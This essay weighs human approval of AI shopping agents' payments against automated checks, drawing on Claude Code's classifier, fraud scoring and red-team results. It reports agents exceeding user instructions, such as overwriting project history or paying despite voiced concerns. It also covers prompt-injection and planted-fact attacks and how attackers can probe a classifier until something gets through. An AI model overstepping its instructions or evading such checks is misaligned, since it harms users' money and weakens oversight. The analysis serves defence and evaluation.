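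That result counts against the argument that a person and a program make different mistakes. However, the testers had no private knowledge to contribute, because everything that made a command dangerous was visible to the classifier. A shopper does have private knowledge, such as that they hate short sleeves. The experiment tested people on the kind of judgement where they have the least advantage over software, so it provides little evidence about whether they would refuse the wrong shirt.

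The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline looks like approval fatigue, but the early rate is more worrying, because testers approved about five in six clearly dangerous commands before they had seen many prompts. Someone who approves one purchase a week is more like a tester at the start of a session. Defenders may therefore be right that shoppers won't tire, but shoppers could still miss most bad requests.

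Some of the decline may also reflect who reaches 50 prompts, since testers who approve everything unread get there sooner than those who read each command. Tiredness may not explain the rest. WorkOS's *Approval fatigue is agent governance's next attack surface* (2026) describes a large field study of healthcare professionals that found no credible evidence that their judgements got worse as they made more of them. WorkOS, a software company, instead blames habit, which breaks would do little to change.

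### Would people do better with something at stake?

The 13.6% estimate is probably too low for real users. Anthropic sells the product that contains the classifier, and it ran the comparison on the kind of command the classifier is designed to block. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose.

Older research on browser warnings suggests that a study's setup can affect whether people heed a warning. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes a 2007 experiment by Schechter and colleagues in which 57 people saw a security warning while logging in to a bank's website. Some used their own passwords, and others played a role with fake ones. Overall, 53% continued past the warning, compared with 36% of those using their own passwords. In a later laboratory study, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to continue, because they felt safe there or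 wanted to finish the task.

Real stakes might reduce careless approvals by about a third. With that reduction, people in Anthropic's experiment would still have approved about 58% of the dangerous commands, down from 86%.

Anthropic also does not report how often the testers refused safe commands. In ordinary use, people refuse 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts. If the testers refused safe commands about that often, they were between four and five times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a safe one, so they were not clicking at random. After 50 prompts, however, they would have refused 5% of dangerous commands and 3% of safe ones, which is barely better than chance.

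People can do far better when they expect trouble. In a browser game, players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure, knowing that some are threats. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, analyses 409,000 of these decisions. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught two-thirds of them. Players missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands.

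But players also refused many safe commands. They blocked a routine command for clearing old build files 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one safe command in five.

Players most often missed a command with an ordinary name that ran a script sending data to an outside server. Although the script's contents appeared in the log just above the prompt, 65% of players approved the command. They were volunteers playing for points, so we can't infer from the game how developers behave at work. But it does suggest that Anthropic's testers missed so much partly because they weren't expecting anything bad, and few shoppers will expect it either.

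### What Claude Code's users do

Many Claude Code users have reduced the number of prompts they see. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the prompts that people still saw. ChatGPT Wallet and Link don't let users switch approval off, so users who tire of the prompts can only approve payments faster.

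Anthropic also compared the harm that occurred under each arrangement, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review and that came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database.

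These are shares of flagged sessions, so differences in which sessions get flagged could produce the gap on their own. Suppose each arrangement has 10,000 sessions, 63 of which involve serious harm. The safety systems flag all the harmful sessions along with some harmless ones, for a total of 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 classifier sessions. Serious harm then appears in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions (63/1,000) and 2.4% of the flagged classifier sessions (63/2,625), although the two arrangements are equally safe.

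Users had also chosen which arrangement to use. Someone working on a live database may prefer to approve each command, which would make manual approval look more dangerous than it is. The comparison could also be biased the other way, because sessions with the classifier can run longer without interruption and so have more time to go wrong. It supports the classifier only weakly, and much less than the experiment does.

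### Is a purchase more like a command or a plan?

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so shoppers may respond differently to a spend request depending on whether it feels like a plan or a permission prompt.

A spend request, like a plan, usually comes once per task. A programmer who rejects a plan often wants a better one and gets it within minutes. Refusing a purchase is less convenient because the shopper has to explain what was wrong and wait for the agent to search again, which makes it tempting to accept something close enough.

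The 39% is also not a catch rate. Nobody planted bad plans, so some of the rejected ones may have been perfectly good.

The resemblance depends on the wallet too, since ChatGPT Wallet's order review is closer to a plan than Link's request to approve an amount.

An experiment with purchases could settle whether people notice a bad request, but the three closest recent studies measure other things. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) asked fifteen annotators how far an agent should be allowed to go towards a purchase in 270 cases. Their answers show when people think an agent should stop and ask, not how well they judge the request when it does. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), 40 people shopped with AI assistants and rated their satisfaction with the chosen items at 4.5 out of 5, but the study did not test whether they would refuse a bad purchase.

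*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) is the closest of the three studies. Its participants did some tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's Operator on others, using websites with manipulative designs. They didn't know the study was about manipulation. While supervising, they watched a playback of what the agent did. Skipping counted as disagreement, and letting it continue counted as approval. This differs from a wallet, which doesn't make the payment unless the user actively approves it.

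None of these studies measures how many bad payment requests people refuse. The rest of the evidence comes from other kinds of checking.

### Why people miss rare problems

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in airport security and cancer screening, where the thing people are looking for almost never appears. The rarer a target is, the more often people miss it when it does appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that when Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%.

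There are two possible explanations. People might become worse at telling targets from everything else, or they might just want stronger evidence before they report one. Signal detection theory separates the two with a pair of formulas, in which *z* converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve:

- Sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)
- Criterion: *c* = −½ × [*z*(catch rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]

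A higher *d′* means someone is better at telling bad requests from good ones, and a higher *c* means they need more convincing before they refuse.

Suppose a shopper refuses 84% of bad requests and 16% of good ones. The *z* values are about 1 and −1, so *d′* is 2 and *c* is 0. After months of good requests, the shopper becomes more trusting and *c* rises to 1. If the shopper can still tell bad requests from good ones as well as before, *d′* stays at 2, but the catch rate falls to 50% and the false alarm rate to about 2%.

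*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 experimental comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much stronger evidence before reporting one (a higher criterion), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (sensitivity) showed no reliable change. Professional screeners and radiologists did not differ detectably from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so selective publication may have exaggerated the effect.

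It is unclear how far this applies to shopping. In most of the experiments, people look for an object in a cluttered image, while a spend request may contain only a few lines. Caruso and colleagues cite a closer comparison, an experiment in which people had to notice when two faces didn't match. The effect appeared only if they learned after each answer whether it was correct. Shoppers often don't learn whether they were right until the parcel arrives days later. In the meta-analysis, the shift was larger with immediate feedback, so the effect on shoppers may be smaller than in many laboratory studies.

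Having their own money at stake should help them too. In the experiments in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards made people quicker and more accurate at finding rare targets. But when reward and rarity had opposing effects, the effect of rarity was stronger.

Slowing people down is less promising. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list forced delays among the remedies that have failed to eliminate the effect. This gives less reason to hope that a face scan will make users think, since it adds a step without giving them anything more to examine.

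Planting extra targets did work. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. The students got better at finding the real Ts when the researchers added 50 displays with a planted T and told them afterwards that it had been there. False alarms stayed rare. Airports already do something similar by projecting images of weapons into scans of passengers' bags, mainly to train and monitor screeners.

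A wallet company could plant fake bad requests in the same way and cancel any that the user approves. This would also measure how often users catch bad requests, a figure missing from the debate. But in further experiments the benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones, so practice at spotting wrong sizes probably wouldn't help anyone spot a fraudulent seller.

### When people heed a warning

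The largest study of how people respond to security prompts gives a more hopeful picture. Akhawe and Felt used data from the Chrome and Firefox browsers to record what happened after more than 25 million warnings in 2013. Some warned that a website might install malicious software, others that it might be a phishing site, which tricks people into giving away information. A third kind warned that the browser couldn't confirm that the connection was secure. The table shows how often users continued anyway:

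| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Insecure connection | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded the warnings about malicious software and phishing, which were almost always correct. The connection warnings were much less reliable, because a badly configured website could trigger one when there was no attack. Users who ignored them may have learned from experience that these warnings were unreliable.

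The design of the two browsers' connection warnings explains only part of the gap between them. Firefox could remember a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the same warning on every visit. Chrome also gave users no way past some warnings on important sites such as PayPal, where they might have been most cautious, and its figure excludes those warnings. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes a later field experiment in which design explained between a third and a half of the gap.

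Felt and colleagues then redesigned Chrome's warning, making the safe choice a bright blue button and the risky one a plain grey link. After Chrome adopted the new version, the share of warnings that users heeded rose from 37% to 62%. The design made users safer by steering them towards leaving, but few of the people the researchers surveyed about the text understood the threat.

This is good evidence that people don't click through everything, but it is weaker support for approving every payment than it may seem. A browser shows a warning only when software has already found something suspicious, so the user only has to take the warning seriously, not find the problem. A spend request appears for every purchase, and nearly all purchases are fine. If a wallet steered people towards refusing, as browser warnings do, they would refuse many good purchases.

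In the same study, Linux users continued past Firefox's phishing warnings 35% of the time, compared with 9% for Windows users. Akhawe and Felt suggest that technically skilled people may be more willing to take the risk. The first people to give an agent access to a payment card are probably technically skilled too, so they may also be more willing to approve a risky payment.

### Bank customers who approve a fraud

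In some frauds, someone posing as a seller, a bank or a relative persuades the victim to approve a payment. The UK had around 185,000 such cases in 2024, with losses of just over £450 million, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Using behavioural economics to understand and prevent authorised push payments fraud*. Many of these victims must have read the payment details carefully and believed the story behind them.

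These figures show that approval often fails to stop fraud. They can't be used to estimate how often it succeeds, because they leave out customers who become suspicious and close the app. Estimating that rate requires showing people both genuine and fraudulent payments.

In *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era*, Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca (2023) tested whether people notice fraudulent payment requests in a simulated UK banking app. Each participant considered three payments: a bill for a new kitchen, a laptop sold on Facebook Marketplace and a tax demand. One was fraudulent and contained clues to the fraud. Participants earned more by making the genuine payments and avoiding the fraudulent one. The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions of the app, and 8,958 people completed all three tasks.

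With a standard app, 22% paid the fraudster, so the catch rate was 78%. That is nearly six times the rate in Anthropic's experiment, but the conditions were much easier. One payment in three was fraudulent, the instructions warned that some might not be legitimate, and participants spent an average of seven minutes on each payment. They were also so suspicious that they completed only 57% of the genuine payments, and someone who turned down 43% of their agent's good purchases would soon stop using it.

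Some versions added prominent buttons for cancelling the payment or saving it for later. Others showed warnings mainly on payments that an algorithm had rated as risky. Treating every uncompleted payment as a refusal gives these approximate rates:

| Version of the app | Catch rate | False alarm rate | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78% | 43% | 0.95 |
| With added buttons | 90% | 57% | 1.1 |
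| With added buttons and risk-based warnings | 96% | 50% | 1.75 |

The buttons alone mostly made people more willing to refuse any payment, genuine or not. Adding risk-based warnings made people much better at telling genuine payments from fraudulent ones, largely because an algorithm had already picked out the suspicious payments. Without the buttons, the warnings raised the share of genuine payments completed by 8 percentage points but didn't significantly reduce fraud.

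Text messages about how much the customer could lose were less effective, reducing the number of people who paid the fraudster by 18%. Their effect was no longer significant when the fraud was the third payment. Akesson and colleagues take this to mean that people became desensitised, but I doubt three payments are enough to show that.

Participants with the standard app improved with practice. When the fraud came first, 27% paid the fraudster, compared with 18% when it came third. The messages may have lost their effect partly because there were fewer mistakes left to prevent.

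Of the three scenarios, the laptop purchase is the most like shopping with an agent, and it fooled the most people. With the standard app, 33% paid for the fake laptop, about twice the rate for the kitchen bill or the tax demand. Even people who expected fraud and took their time missed a third of the dishonest sellers.

People probably check payment requests less carefully outside an experiment. Finextra's *Banks scam warnings failing to stop their customers taking risks* reports a survey in which only 33% of UK adults said they read their bank's fraud warnings before paying.

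### Managers who review company accounts

People have checked each other's spending at companies for much longer than they have approved AI agents' payments in wallets. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners regularly surveys its members about frauds that employees commit against their employers. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries.

ACFE's results appear to strongly favour human review. Organisations where managers reviewed accounts and transactions had a median loss of $84,000 per fraud, compared with $186,000 where they didn't. The typical fraud lasted 10 months with management review and 18 months without it. Management review was associated with the largest difference in losses of the 18 controls ACFE examined.

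But organisations that review their accounts tend to be better run in other ways. Those with a code of conduct had a 50% lower median loss, almost as large a difference as the 55% for management review. A code of conduct doesn't detect false invoices, so much of its apparent benefit must come from other traits of the organisations that have one, and the same is probably true of management review. Size matters too, since 79% of organisations with at least 100 employees had management review, compared with 41% of smaller ones.

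Other ACFE figures are less favorable to management review, which was in place in 71% of the fraud cases. It was the first to uncover the fraud in only 13% of cases, while tips, mostly from employees, uncovered 43%. The frauds that managers found had typically been running for a year. As with bank customers, though, these figures can't show what share of frauds managers catch, because a fraud that a manager stopped at the outset may never have become a case.

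Fraudsters also try to deceive managers. They created false paper documents in 39% of cases and altered genuine ones in 33%. A manager who read every page could still have approved the payment. An agent deceived by a fake shop may pass on an equally convincing request.

Managers have one advantage over shoppers because they can look at many payments together. Twelve $900 invoices from the same unknown supplier stand out, even if each one looks ordinary by itself. A user who sees one spend request at a time can't spot this pattern unless the wallet shows the requests together.

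## Whether automated checks do better

A shopper judges one spend request at a time, while software can compare each request with all the user's past purchases and millions of other people's payments. Software also applies the same test to the thousandth payment as to the first. How much this protects anyone depends on what the software compares. Automated checks on agent payments can include fixed limits, fraud scoring, and classifiers that compare an action with the user's instructions, and each misses different bad payments.

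### Fixed limits

A payment rule might be "up to $80, only from SSense, before Friday." When the agent tries to pay, the wallet or card issuer checks the amount, seller and date against the rule and allows the payment only if all three fit. The same details always produce the same result, whatever the agent has read on a web page.

The typical miss is a bad purchase within the limits, such as a medium shirt for $75. The typical false alarm is the right shirt at $80.40 after tax. The software has worked correctly in both cases, so only a better-chosen limit would help.

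A limit caps the loss, however badly the agent behaves. AP2's designers assume that nobody can prevent prompt injection and rely on limits to contain the damage.

But someone has to set the limits. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, examined the two sample shopping agents that come with AP2. The agent for purchases made in the user's absence sets a list of permitted sellers and a price range. The agent for purchases that the user confirms sets no limits, so AP2's software finds no violations. A developer who builds on the second agent without adding limits is relying on the user to notice a wrong price or seller.

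Simple rules can also check a payment against other records. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), a test of how AI models spend money when some sellers are dishonest, recorded 141 scam events. Of these, 112 were repeat charges or prices above the seller's own list price. A program can catch repeat charges by searching the buyer's receipts, and inflated prices by comparing the price charged with the list price.

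Comparing prices works less well when honest sellers' prices vary. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) simulated agents buying small online services, using figures from real transactions. Their system flagged 410 of 411 accidental double payments, but only 3% of overcharges of 15% to 70%. About 15% of honest purchases also cost at least 15% more than the quoted price, so a stricter rule would have stopped many of them. A shopping wallet should do better, at least under AP2, where the seller signs the final basket before the charge.

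The bluntest rule is to refuse agents altogether. JPMorgan Chase blocks agents that shop with a customer's card number, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards*. Such a rule stops every payment the bank recognises as an agent's, good or bad.

### Fraud scoring

Fraud scoring estimates how likely a payment is to be fraudulent:

1. The bank or card network collects the details of the payment, such as the amount, time, place and seller.
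2. Its software compares them with the customer's history. It might calculate how far the amount exceeds the customer's usual spending, or how often the customer has used this seller.
3. A model trained on past payments, each labelled genuine or fraudulent, turns these comparisons into a probability of fraud.
4. The bank approves payments with a low probability and reviews or declines the rest.

Ogunsusi (2026), who works in fraud risk at American Express, tested four fraud-detection models in *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity*. Ogunsusi trained them on four-fifths of a public set of about 1.3 million computer-generated card payments and tested them on the rest. The best model caught 1,429 of 1,501 frauds (95%) and wrongly flagged 720 of roughly 260,000 legitimate payments (0.28%). Another caught about 38 more frauds but raised about 1,400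 more false alarms. Because the payments were computer-generated, the results illustrate the method but don't show how well real banks detect fraud.

Ogunsusi then added simulated AI agents, each with a spending limit and a permitted range of purchases. The system rejected every payment outside an agent's permitted range by applying a fixed limit. It approved 27% of payments from agents that an attacker had taken over. It approved 35% of all frauds in this simulation, but these made up only 17% of the total value of fraud, so it mostly missed small ones. It held up 1.03% of genuine payments.

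A hijacked agent is hard for automated checks to detect because much about the payment is normal. The agent and the card are the right ones, and the amount may be ordinary. An agent misled by planted text looks much the same to a bank.

Fraud scoring isn't meant to catch the medium shirt. Its false alarms are typically genuine purchases that are unusual for the buyer, such as a first order from a foreign shop. A user's first purchases through an agent may look unusual too.

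### How Claude Code's classifier decides

Checking for the wrong shirt requires comparing the purchase with what the user asked for. The best-documented classifier of this kind checks programming commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes the steps:

1. Low-risk actions skip the classifier. These include reading files and editing files inside the project, where a programmer can undo changes.
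2. Other actions go to a fast first stage, which answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking.
3. If the first stage flags an action, a second stage works through the same material step by step and makes the decision.
4. If the second stage blocks the action, the agent receives the reason, along with an instruction to find a safer route and not to work around the block.
5. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user. If it is running without a user present, it shuts down.

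The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations, so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and also removes the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might have planted text. (A separate program scans that content for planted instructions and warns the agent.)

Without the removed material, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. But when Anthropic's engineers put the material back, the classifier got worse at catching agents that exceeded their instructions. When they also took away the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested.

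The March post gives these error rates:

| Test | Cases | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real cases of an agent overstepping, missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data, missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts false alarms by about 95%, but it also makes the classifier miss two to three times as many dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for everyday mistakes, but also the least certain. It comes from nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic conceded that someone who reviews every action carefully might be worse off with the classifier.

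In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly counted the user's request as consent. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A shopping classifier could easily make the same mistake, for instance by treating "order my usual groceries" as permission to buy the shop's annual membership.

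*ScamWorld* (2026) tested shopping agents on simulated fraudulent websites. Agents raised a concern about a payment in 1,433 cases and paid anyway in 328 of them (23%). Deceived agents that had voiced a concern usually cited the user's request as their reason for continuing, and some treated a spending limit as approval for an unexpected fee. These stated reasons may not be why they continued, and agents with an explicit budget weren't clearly more likely to go ahead.

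### The outside tests

By August, Anthropic had results from two outside groups. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real programming sessions. Anthropic used the successful ones to strengthen the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested it again, including on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Among these unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of the ones the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of the ones the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

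Because the classifier hadn't seen these attacks before, this is fairly good evidence that it had improved in general and hadn't just learned Apollo's examples. The 7% is a poor guide to everyday use, since Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

Anthropic commissioned the second test from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios, some aimed at financial fraud, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with the classifier on.

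The same report shows that even with the classifier off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, or about once in 1,100 attempts. That left the classifier almost nothing to stop, so the test is very weak evidence of how many attacks it catches beyond those the models already resist, though it is strong evidence that the models resist this set of attacks.

The results for a rival product show more clearly what an automated reviewer can add, because the agent was easier to fool and left more attacks for the reviewer to catch. Attacks on an OpenAI model in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic review. The reviewer therefore appears to have stopped about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

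### American Express's check against recorded intent

American Express wants to compare purchases with instructions too. Its system, Intent Intelligence, works in four stages, according to the company's *Building Trust in AI-Powered Transactions* (2026) and The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework*:

1. The agent's software records what the user wants, including limits such as the seller and maximum price. The user proves their identity and approves the record.
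2. The system creates an identifier for the record and a token that carries its main limits.
3. The agent uses the token to request a payment credential, which replaces the real card number. American Express first checks that the record is still valid and that the request satisfies its limits.
4. The credential works only within the approved limits, and the company can compare later steps of the purchase with the record as well.

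Infobae's *Crean un sistema para frenar compras no autorizadas por humanos* (2026) reports an example that Hannah Bozian, a vice-president at American Express, gave TechCrunch. A user asks for white Nike shoes in size 9, the agent mistakenly sends the order to Adidas, and American Express blocks the payment before it goes through.

How hard this mistake is to catch depends on where the agent shops. If it orders from Adidas's own website, the seller's name reveals the mistake, and a fixed limit would be enough to catch it. In Inc. Russia's account, however, the agent picks Adidas shoes, which it could do at a shop that also sells Nike. The seller and price might then both be acceptable, so American Express would have to know what was in the basket. The company plans to use basket details for this, but its page *The next generation of commerce* listed the specification for them as still under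 development in spring 2026.

Besides a price and a seller, the record can include an expiry date, delay a purchase until a product is back in stock, or allow travel insurance only once the flights are booked, according to etailment's *American Express* (2026). Software can check all of these against facts.

Ordinary requests are often vaguer. Visa has a comparable check. The *Agentic Commerce Platform Developer Guide* from Cybersource, a payments company Visa owns, gives the example of a customer who wants black running shoes in size 10.5, for at most $150, that are "rated positively." The size and price are definite, but people could disagree about whether 3.9 stars from twelve reviewers counts as a positive rating. American Express says it may be unable to verify wishes such as "best" and "really nice."

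The system still depends on a person's approval, but at an earlier step. If the agent records size 8 by mistake and the user approves the record without noticing, the check will enforce the wrong size.

### Error rates for payment checks

Intent Intelligence had no live integrations in October 2026, according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026), so there were no real purchases to calculate error rates from. The nearest published figures come from tests of other systems.

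Srivastava and Paul, who work at the company Gordon AI, tested their fraud detectors on twenty kinds of bad payment. The detectors flagged 6.5% of honest sessions. They caught 90% of payments over an agent's limit, but on eight of the twenty kinds they did no better than chance.

One of the twenty was a mismatch between what the agent said it was doing and what it paid for. The detectors caught 59% of these, in a sample of only 46. A language model that read the agent's reasoning but not the payment caught 5%, since the reasoning alone contained no contradiction. Even 59% overstates the protection a shopper would get, because the detectors compared the payment with the agent's stated purpose rather than with the shopper's request. If an agent misheard "large" as "medium", said it was buying a medium, and did so, the detectors would have missed the error.

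Louck and colleagues built a check for AP2 that compares each line of the basket with the listing the agent displayed and ties every request for card details to the session of the user who made it. This blocked two kinds of manipulated purchase with no false alarms. For a third kind, the researchers put a factual claim on the seller's page that led the agent to choose a more expensive product. This worked 73.3% of the time on the newer of the Google models they tested for AP2's sample agents. The check couldn't block these purchases because the basket matched the listing exactly. In such cases, their system asks the user to confirm any spending the original instruction didn't authorise, unless the user has already stated a budget that covers it.

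So the best results come from comparing exact details. When a purchase is merely a bad choice, this system goes back to asking a person.

### When one payment in a thousand is bad

Even an accurate classifier stops many good payments if bad ones are rare. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is bad. A classifier has a catch rate of 89%, as Claude Code's had for planted commands, and a false alarm rate of 1%. In 100,000 payments, 100 are bad and 99,900 are good:

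- Bad payments stopped: 89% × 100 = 89
- Good payments stopped: 1% × 99,900 = 999

The classifier stops about 11 good payments for each bad one it catches.

The ratio depends heavily on how common bad payments are. With the catch rate still at 89%, these are the good payments stopped for each bad one caught:

| Share of payments that are bad | 1% false alarm rate | 0.4% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
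| 1 in 100 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 | 4.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 112 | 45 |

This is why Ogunsusi's fraud model looks so good, with one false alarm for every two frauds caught. About one payment in 170 in that data was fraudulent. If the rate were one in 1,000, a model with the same error rates would stop about three good payments for each fraud it caught.

Using several checks at once makes false alarms more common. Srivastava and Paul found that seven detectors, each set to flag 10% of honest payments, would together send 47% of payments for review.

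Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks something in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, and calls this evidence that the classifier is useful. It may well be, but false alarms alone could produce that figure. At a false alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a session of 26 harmless actions would have a 10% chance of at least one block.

After a false alarm in Claude Code, the agent usually needs only one retry because it finds another way to do the job. A shopping agent may have no other way to buy a particular shirt, so a wallet that blocked all 1,088 suspicious payments in the example would annoy a lot of customers. If it asked users to approve those payments instead, they would see 1,088 requests rather than 100,000, and about one in 12 would be bad. Judging from the research on rare targets, people should be better at spotting bad payments at that rate than at one in 1,000.

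### A valid payment for the wrong thing

A classifier can check a purchase only against the intent it is given, so it can't help a shopper who hates short sleeves but never said so.

de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026), in *RAILS*, make a broader version of this argument. An agent can have valid authorisation and make a valid payment to an honest seller who delivers exactly what it ordered, and the user can still lose out because the agent ordered the wrong thing. One of their examples is an agent that books non-refundable flights for the wrong week. Checking that the agent was allowed to buy flights doesn't establish that it bought the right ones.

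Clearing is a proposed further step in which the parties write down what the agent must achieve, collect evidence of what it did, and make the payment final only if the evidence is good enough. This would catch the mistake with the flights if the record contained the right dates, but not the one with the sleeves, because clearing compares the purchase with the same incomplete record.

Supporters of classifiers can reply that the record needn't stay incomplete. A wallet could record that the user returns every short-sleeved shirt, or prompt the user once about sleeves and store the answer. This should work well for groceries and other repeat purchases, but it helps less when someone is buying their first tent and may not know what they care about until they see one.

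Sometimes the seller has left something out. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) describes an agent that read everything a resort's page showed for the chosen dates and still couldn't tell whether the stay fitted the budget. A better model or a fuller record of the user's wishes wouldn't solve that. The safe course is for the agent to treat the question as open and go back to the user, as AP2 allows when a limit remains unresolved.

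### Mistakes the agent and classifier share

A classifier built on a language model may be fooled by whatever fooled the agent. In March, Claude Code's classifier and agent both ran on Anthropic's Claude models. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan add that models used as judges tend to favour longer answers and their own output.

How often related models fail together seems to vary a lot. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed all 26 tests involving dishonest sellers, while GPT-6 Luna passed two. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests to pay again for data it had already bought, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine times. A strong model could therefore catch many of the mistakes a weaker related model makes. But a classifier has to check many actions, which gives companies a reason to choose a cheap model for it.

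Other errors are widespread. Louck and colleagues tested misleading factual claims, which worked on all seventeen Google models they tried. They also tried two models from other companies, and the claims worked on one of them only 1.2% of the time. A classifier from a different company might therefore help, if the wallet company picked the right one.

Keeping web pages away from the classifier, as Anthropic does, works well against planted instructions but less well against false facts. Suppose a seller falsely claims that the $50 shirt has sold out, and the agent buys the $75 one. A classifier that receives only the instruction and the purchase finds a blue shirt within the $80 limit. To check whether a cheaper one was available, it would need a source that the seller doesn't control, because the seller's page contains the false claim.

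### Attackers can practise

A scammer can practise on a classifier that thousands of people use by opening an account and learning what gets through. Practising on a particular shopper is harder because it risks alerting them.

A low miss rate is less reassuring under those conditions. If each new attack had an independent 7% chance of getting past the classifier, an attacker who tried ten would have a 52% chance of succeeding at least once. Handing control to the user after three blocks in a row, as Claude Code does, would reduce that chance to about 20%, but an attacker with many accounts could keep trying.

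Practice also helps defenders. Apollo's attacks led to a better classifier, which Anthropic could give to every user at once, while retraining a million shoppers would take much longer. A card network may also notice someone testing the same trick on many accounts. Whether attackers or defenders gain more probably depends on how quickly the company learns about successful attacks, and with purchases it may not find out until customers complain.

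### What still gets through

The programmer Simon Willison accepts that a classifier is better than asking people to approve every few steps, but he is concerned that 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment would still have gone through. He also wants more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection results, and doubts that any version of the classifier could stop an agent from following plausible instructions to install malicious software.

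The automated check missed far less than the paid testers did, so it is the better of the two for programming commands. But that doesn't show that its 11% miss rate is low enough. Willison would rather run agents where they can't reach the data or tools that would let them do serious harm.

For payments, that means keeping the fixed limits even when the classifier is good. Suppose attackers attempt 100 bad payments and the classifier misses 11. If each payment token is capped at $60, the victims lose at most $660 in total. If each payment could instead go up to a $5,000 credit limit, the same 11 misses could cost them $55,000.

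## What the approval screen tells the person

A spending cap limits the damage when a bad payment gets past the software. The user has to stop that payment using only the approval screen and their memory. If a bad request looks exactly like a good one, even a careful user can't catch it.

This puts a ceiling on the catch rate. Let *v* be the share of bad requests in which the screen reveals the problem, and *f* the user's false alarm rate. A user who spots every visible problem will still refuse the other bad requests only as often as good ones, so:

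Highest possible catch rate = *v* + (1 − *v*) × *f*

Suppose the screen reveals the problem in 8 of 20 bad requests, and the user refuses all 8. The other 12 look like good requests, which the user refuses 5% of the time, so the user catches 0.6 of them on average. That makes the catch rate 43%. A screen that reveals more of the problems can raise that rate, but reminders to read carefully can't, because the user already catches every problem the screen reveals.

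### Which fact would expose the problem

ChatGPT Wallet shows the merchant, the items, the total cost and the selected card, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay*. Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* lists what an agent must or may include in a Link spend request. The table compares both with what a user would need to know.

| Bad payment | Fact that would expose it | Link | ChatGPT Wallet |
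|---|---|---|---|
| Agent picked the wrong size or date | The exact item, next to the user's instruction | Item only if the agent includes it | Items |
| Planted text led to a dearer shop | The real seller, the price and a cheaper alternative | Amount always; seller's name sometimes comes from the agent | Merchant and total |
| Agent accepted an unwanted fee | A breakdown of the total | Optional | Total |
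| Seller is fraudulent | Other buyers' complaints | No field for it | Not among the listed details |
| Thief controls the agent | That the user never asked for this | Any request reveals it | Any request reveals it |
| User would regret the purchase | Recent spending, return terms | No field for it | Not among the listed details |

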